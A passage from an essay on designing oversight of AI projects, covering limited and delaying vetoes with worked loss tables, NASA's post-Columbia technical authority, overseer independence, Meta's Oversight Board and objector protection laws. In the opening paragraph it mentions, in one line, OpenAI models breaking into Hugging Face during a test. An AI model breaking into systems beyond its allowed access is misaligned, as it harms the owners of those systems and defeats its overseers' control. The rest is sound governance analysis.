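The simplest way to limit a veto is to narrow its scope. If an overseer can block only the most capable models, even one whose values oppose the project can't stop a tool that sorts customer complaints. But harm can come from outside the scope, as it did when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. Teams may also describe a project so that it falls just outside the rules, so someone other than the team should decide what the veto covers.

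A deadline stops an overseer from holding up a project indefinitely without refusing it. Its effect depends on whether a missed deadline means approval or refusal. For the 20 amber projects in the earlier example, approval by default is better only when a false approval is less than 9 times as bad as a false block.

Either default can also tempt someone to stall. A team has a reason to hand over its evidence late if its project will be approved when time runs out, and an overseer who can block a project by doing nothing has no need to review it. The review period could instead start once the team has delivered everything on an agreed list. If the overseer then missed the deadline, a higher body would decide.

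Committees face the same problem with their voting rules. Schuett and colleagues warn that requiring a large majority or a high quorum can bias an ethics board toward inaction. Inaction lets a release go ahead if the board has to vote to block it, but if the board has to vote to approve it, a few members can stop it by staying away. A board that can meet only at the company's request also can't respond properly to an emergency.

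If overseers must give written reasons for a veto, it is harder for them to refuse a project without reading the file, and the team learns what to fix. But overseers may then favor objections that are easy to document. An experienced reviewer may notice that a model is behaving strangely before anyone can explain why. A company could let overseers pause a project briefly over a worry they can't yet explain, and require written reasons for anything longer.

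Approval criteria set in advance make sabotage easier to recognize, but teams may learn to game them, and no list covers a danger that nobody has thought of. An overseer should probably be able to add a criterion, but only by citing a new finding that justifies it.

An appeal can correct a bad refusal, but it takes time, and whoever hears it needs enough technical knowledge to judge the dispute. Letting opponents also challenge approvals, as in Zurich, would keep appeals from favoring the project team but would add more delay.

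### A delaying veto in the 100-project example

A delaying veto can reduce the harm from a skeptic's caution while keeping most of the benefits. Suppose the skeptic can block the red projects but can only send the amber ones for a further test. The test is right 80 percent of the time, for harmful and sound projects alike. Each test, including the wait for it, adds 0.2 units of loss, for a total of 4 units. The skeptic must approve the projects that pass and can block those that fail.

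On average, the test catches 1.6 of the 2 harmful amber projects and wrongly fails 3.6 of the 18 sound ones. The averages for all 100 projects are:

| Arrangement | Harmful projects approved | Sound projects blocked | Loss from testing | Total loss if true ratio is 4 | Total loss if true ratio is 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate has a full veto | 3 | 9 | 0 | 21 | 66 |
| Skeptic has a full veto | 1 | 27 | 0 | 31 | 46 |
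| Skeptic can only delay amber projects | 1.4 | 12.6 | 4 | 22.2 | 43.2 |

A skeptic with a delaying veto does almost as well as a moderate when the stakes are low, and better than a skeptic with a full veto when they are high. A company choosing between the moderate and the skeptic with a delaying veto should prefer the skeptic if it thinks there is more than a 5 percent chance that the true ratio is 19 rather than 4.

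The arrangement works because the skeptic and the moderate would make the same decision about every project once they have the test results. An amber project that passes has about a 2.7 percent chance of harm, which is low enough for the skeptic, while one that fails has about a 31 percent chance, which is too high even for the moderate.

At a ratio of 19, the test is worth waiting for only if it is right more than 75 percent of the time. If it were right 70 percent of the time, the loss would be 48.8 units, and the full veto would be better. The full veto would also be better at this ratio than a test that is right 80 percent of the time if each test added more than 0.34 units of loss, as it might when a few weeks' delay lets a rival release first.

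This is a serious limitation for the most capable AI models, because there is no agreed test for their worst risks. A delaying veto over these models may expire before anyone has established how serious those risks are.

### Having someone else review the skeptic

Another way to limit skeptics is to let them investigate and object, but have someone with milder views review the result. *Optimal Agency Bias and Regulatory Review* (Bubb and Warren, 2014) uses this idea to explain why American presidents appoint agency heads with stronger views than their own. People who care a lot about a problem search harder for it, but tend to overreact to what they find. A reviewer whose views are closer to the president's corrects the overreaction, which makes it safer to appoint someone with strong views.

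An earlier draft, *Optimal Agency Bias and Regulatory Review* (2012), gives an example from the Obama administration. In 2010 the Environmental Protection Agency, under the environmentalist Lisa Jackson, proposed a much stricter limit on ozone. The following year, the White House office that reviews regulations stopped the proposal. Cass Sunstein, a supporter of cost-benefit analysis, led that office. President Obama had appointed both Jackson and Sunstein.

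An invented AI company can illustrate the draft's mathematics. An investigator looks for hazards in the company's models, and finding one with probability *p* takes 250*p*² units of effort. The company then adds safeguards of strength *s*, which have 100*s* units of benefit and 50*s*² units of drawbacks. The leaders would choose a strength of 1, for a net gain of 50 units. A zealous investigator gives the benefit three times as much weight and would choose a strength of 3.

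| Investigator | Who sets the safeguards | Strength | Chance of finding a hazard | Leaders' average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the leaders' views | Investigator | 1 | 10% | 5 |
| Zealous | Investigator | 3 | 90% | −135 |
| Shares the leaders' views | Reviewer who agrees with the leaders | 1 | 10% | 5 |
| Zealous | Reviewer who agrees with the leaders | 1 | 50% | 25 |

A zealot working alone finds nearly every hazard but imposes safeguards that do more harm than good by the leaders' standards. A reviewer can correct those safeguards but has nothing to correct without the zealot. Together they do five times as well for the leaders as a lone investigator who shares the leaders' views. The zealot searches less when someone else will choose the safeguards, so the leaders do slightly better still with a reviewer a little stricter than they are. If the reviewer preferred a safeguard strength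 of 1.25, the zealot would find 59 percent of hazards and the leaders' gain would rise to about 28.

The arrangement can fail if the investigator's views differ so much from the reviewer's that the investigator hides information. Suppose a hazard is equally likely to be major or minor, and the investigator, a zealot, learns that it is minor. If the zealot reports this, the reviewer will choose weaker safeguards than the zealot wants. If the zealot keeps quiet, the reviewer will assume an average hazard and may choose safeguards that even the zealot thinks excessive. By Bubb and Warren's formula, this zealot will be honest only if major hazards are at least nine times as serious as minor ones. Otherwise, the leaders may need to appoint someone less zealous or require the investigator to disclose all test results.

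Bubb and Warren illustrate their theory with historical cases but do not test it against other explanations, such as presidents rewarding their supporters. If the theory is right, a veto that someone can override may weaken the objection that leaders give vetoes to mild candidates, because leaders risk less by appointing a sharp critic if they know someone will review the critic's refusals.

Like the ally principle, the theory fits less well when the overseer exists to protect outsiders from the company's leaders. In that case, the power to override the veto should belong to someone who answers to the public or to the body whose mission the overseer is meant to defend.

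### NASA's separation of safety from schedule

NASA built a system with some of these features after the space shuttle Columbia broke apart in 2003, killing its seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Recommendations* called for an independent engineering authority that alone could waive the shuttle program's technical standards. The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for the program's schedule or budget.

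The board didn't want people under pressure to launch on time to decide which standards to relax. But engineers who aren't responsible for the schedule have less reason to consider the effects of a delay.

NASA first gave the authority to individual experts, each responsible for one system or field of engineering. Their funding came from a common pool, and they did not report to program managers. According to SpaceRef, a task group that assessed NASA's response to the accident judged that it had met the intent of the board's management recommendations.

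Within about a year, NASA's new administrator, Michael Griffin, moved the authority into the agency's existing engineering departments, which reported through a separate chain of command from the programs. Griffin's *The Role of Governance* argues that without this separation, either the pressure to control costs and meet deadlines or the desire for technical perfection would dominate. The two chains met only at the top of the agency, so Griffin settled the disputes that nobody below him could resolve.

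In one such dispute, in June 2006, NASA's safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, and its chief engineer, Chris Scolese, declined to endorse the launch of the shuttle Discovery because foam from the external fuel tank might break off and damage the shuttle. Spaceflight Now reported that no shuttle had previously flown with a system formally classified as an "unacceptable risk". Griffin decided to launch anyway.

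O'Connor and Scolese accepted the decision because they saw a threat to the shuttle but not directly to its crew. If foam damaged Discovery, the astronauts could shelter on the International Space Station until a rescue flight arrived, as the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch* reported. Discovery flew in July and returned safely, but that doesn't prove Griffin was right, because even with a 5 percent risk of serious damage, 19 flights in 20 would have gone well.

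Griffin cites the episode as evidence that the system worked, though he was judging his own decision. The separation did bring the objection to the person in charge, and the public learned of it before the launch. But the two officials had no final veto and could only make Griffin take responsibility for the risk.

Their successors' independence later weakened. GAO's *NASA Human Space Exploration* (2017), a report by the US government's audit office, found that officials overseeing engineering and safety in NASA's new deep-space programs also held jobs in those programs. They therefore had to watch costs and deadlines while judging whether the work was safe. NASA replied that the dual roles had worked well, but separated the roles for engineering in 2018 and for safety in 2019.

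The problem has since taken another form. In February 2026, NASA's outside safety panel warned that fixed-price contracts for spacecraft still in development had reduced the agency's ability to oversee the work, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026). One of those spacecraft was Boeing's Starliner, whose 2024 test flight went so badly that its two astronauts came home months late on another company's capsule. "The path we took did not reflect NASA at our best," NASA's current administrator, Jared Isaacman, said in remarks quoted by Aerospace America.

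The panel wants technical authority to be independent of cost and schedule pressure, consistent across programs, properly funded and supported by leaders. NASA had accepted most of that after the Columbia accident, but still needed outsiders to point out when it slipped. An organization that buys AI could make a similar mistake if its overseer can veto a system but its contracts don't require the seller to let anyone examine it.

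### Protection against dismissal and capture

If someone outside the project appoints the overseer, project teams and their managers can't choose a weak one. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a special committee could appoint an ethics board's first members, who would then choose later members. If the company chose them instead, it could change the board's direction over time. But a board that selects its own members can also drift, perhaps by admitting only people who agree with it. Schuett and colleagues leave open who should oversee a powerful ethics board, but suggest that a central body might supervise the boards of several companies.

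Fixed terms protect overseers who make unpopular decisions. Schuett and colleagues would allow a board member to be removed only for a special reason, such as breaking the board's code of conduct, and only by a special majority. A member's decisions about projects should never be grounds for removal. A single long term would also spare overseers from worrying about reappointment.

Protecting an overseer from removal can leave a company stuck with a bad choice. Suppose a company with a true ratio of 19 appoints an apparent skeptic who might turn out to be an opponent and block everything. A skeptic's decisions lose 46 units, a moderate's lose 66, and an opponent's lose 90. Even if the company can't remove the person, the appointment is better than choosing a moderate unless the chance of getting an opponent is above 45 percent. At a ratio of 4, the moderate is better whatever that chance is.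 Strong protection therefore makes most sense for overseers of the most dangerous projects.

Separate funding keeps a company from punishing a refusal by cutting the overseer's budget. A company can pay several years in advance through a trust, but it then has less control over a board that wastes the money or does little work.

Access to systems and staff protects overseers from a subtler kind of capture, in which the company controls what they see. Schuett and colleagues note that a company can bury important facts in long documents or supply them late. They advise boards to compare several sources, since management's reports may be too positive and whistleblowers' too negative. Members could also attend research teams' meetings. This takes time, which is a problem for boards whose members work only an hour or two a week. Wider access also increases the risk of leaks and gives overseers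 more chances to become friends with the people they review.

Boards inside a company get information more easily, while outside boards are better protected from reprisals. A company could get both advantages by giving the veto to an outside board and having a small full-time staff inside the company investigate for it. The outside board would have to control the investigators' pay and careers, or the company could put pressure on them instead of on the board.

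A published record of overrides would show outsiders whether a company respects its overseer. Outsiders learned of the delay requests by OpenAI's committee from court testimony rather than from such a record. Publication might make leaders reluctant to override a mistaken refusal. It might also lead them to press the overseer privately to withdraw refusals, so the record should include withdrawn refusals too. If the details would help hackers or competitors, a company could publish the number of cases immediately and the reasons later.

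### Meta's Oversight Board in 2026

Meta's Oversight Board has more of these protections than other corporate ethics boards. Meta gives a trust several years of funding at a time, and the trust funds a separate company that contracts with the board's members. Members serve three-year terms, renewable twice. When Schuett and colleagues examined it in 2023, the board had 22 members and an annual budget of $20 million.

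By July 2026, Meta's Oversight Board had issued more than 200 decisions that bound Meta to restore or remove particular content, and more than 300 recommendations. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, by board members Yoshino and Lemos (2026), reports that Meta has adopted about 75 percent of the recommendations in whole or in part, by the board's own count. A high rate could also mean that the board mostly recommends things Meta is willing to do.

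In March 2026 the board raised human rights concerns about the worldwide rollout of Community Notes, a feature that lets users add context to posts, but it had no power to stop Meta. Meta loses very little by obeying a ruling about one post, so its compliance is weak evidence that an AI company would obey a ruling against a model worth billions of dollars. Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to accept a strong outside board, because it would reduce the companies' control.

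Yoshino and Lemos nevertheless think AI companies should copy much of the structure. They want funding a company cannot take back, fixed and staggered terms, removal only for cause, and published reasons for each decision. They also want each body to have a clear list of what it can decide and what it can only recommend, and they want the company to respond publicly to both. As members of the board, they have an interest in its reputation, though they acknowledge it is far from perfect.

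They use these standards to criticize Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints directors to the company's board. By July 2026 its appointees held a majority of the seats, which gave the trust more influence over Anthropic as a whole than the Oversight Board has over Meta. But Yoshino and Lemos point out that trustees serve only one-year terms, that shareholders have poorly understood powers to override them, and that the trust's governing agreement is not public. Leaver's model of regulators suggests that such short terms could make overseers more lenient.

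### Laws that protect objectors

Company rules can protect an overseer only as long as the company keeps those rules, but some objectors also have legal protection. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents at companies that develop the most advanced AI models. Employers may not retaliate against these employees for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide a way to report such dangers anonymously.

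The law protects employees who report a danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities, their superiors, or colleagues with authority to deal with the problem. It does not list outside evaluators such as METR, so it may be of limited help to a researcher like Korbak, whose dispute with OpenAI concerned communication with METR. It also protects reports of danger more clearly than refusals to sign, so an overseer who blocks a release would be safer explaining the danger in writing to someone the law lists.

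The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further on independence. Companies that sign it agree to have qualified outside evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a suitable evaluator. Under the code, one sign of a healthy safety culture is that a company doesn't retaliate against workers who report serious risks to the authorities. Signing is voluntary, but the companies have binding duties under the EU's AI Act whether or not they sign.

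The California law and the European code make it easier for a skeptic to warn people about a dangerous project, but neither requires a company to give anyone a veto. That power has to come from the company's own rules, a contract or a regulator.
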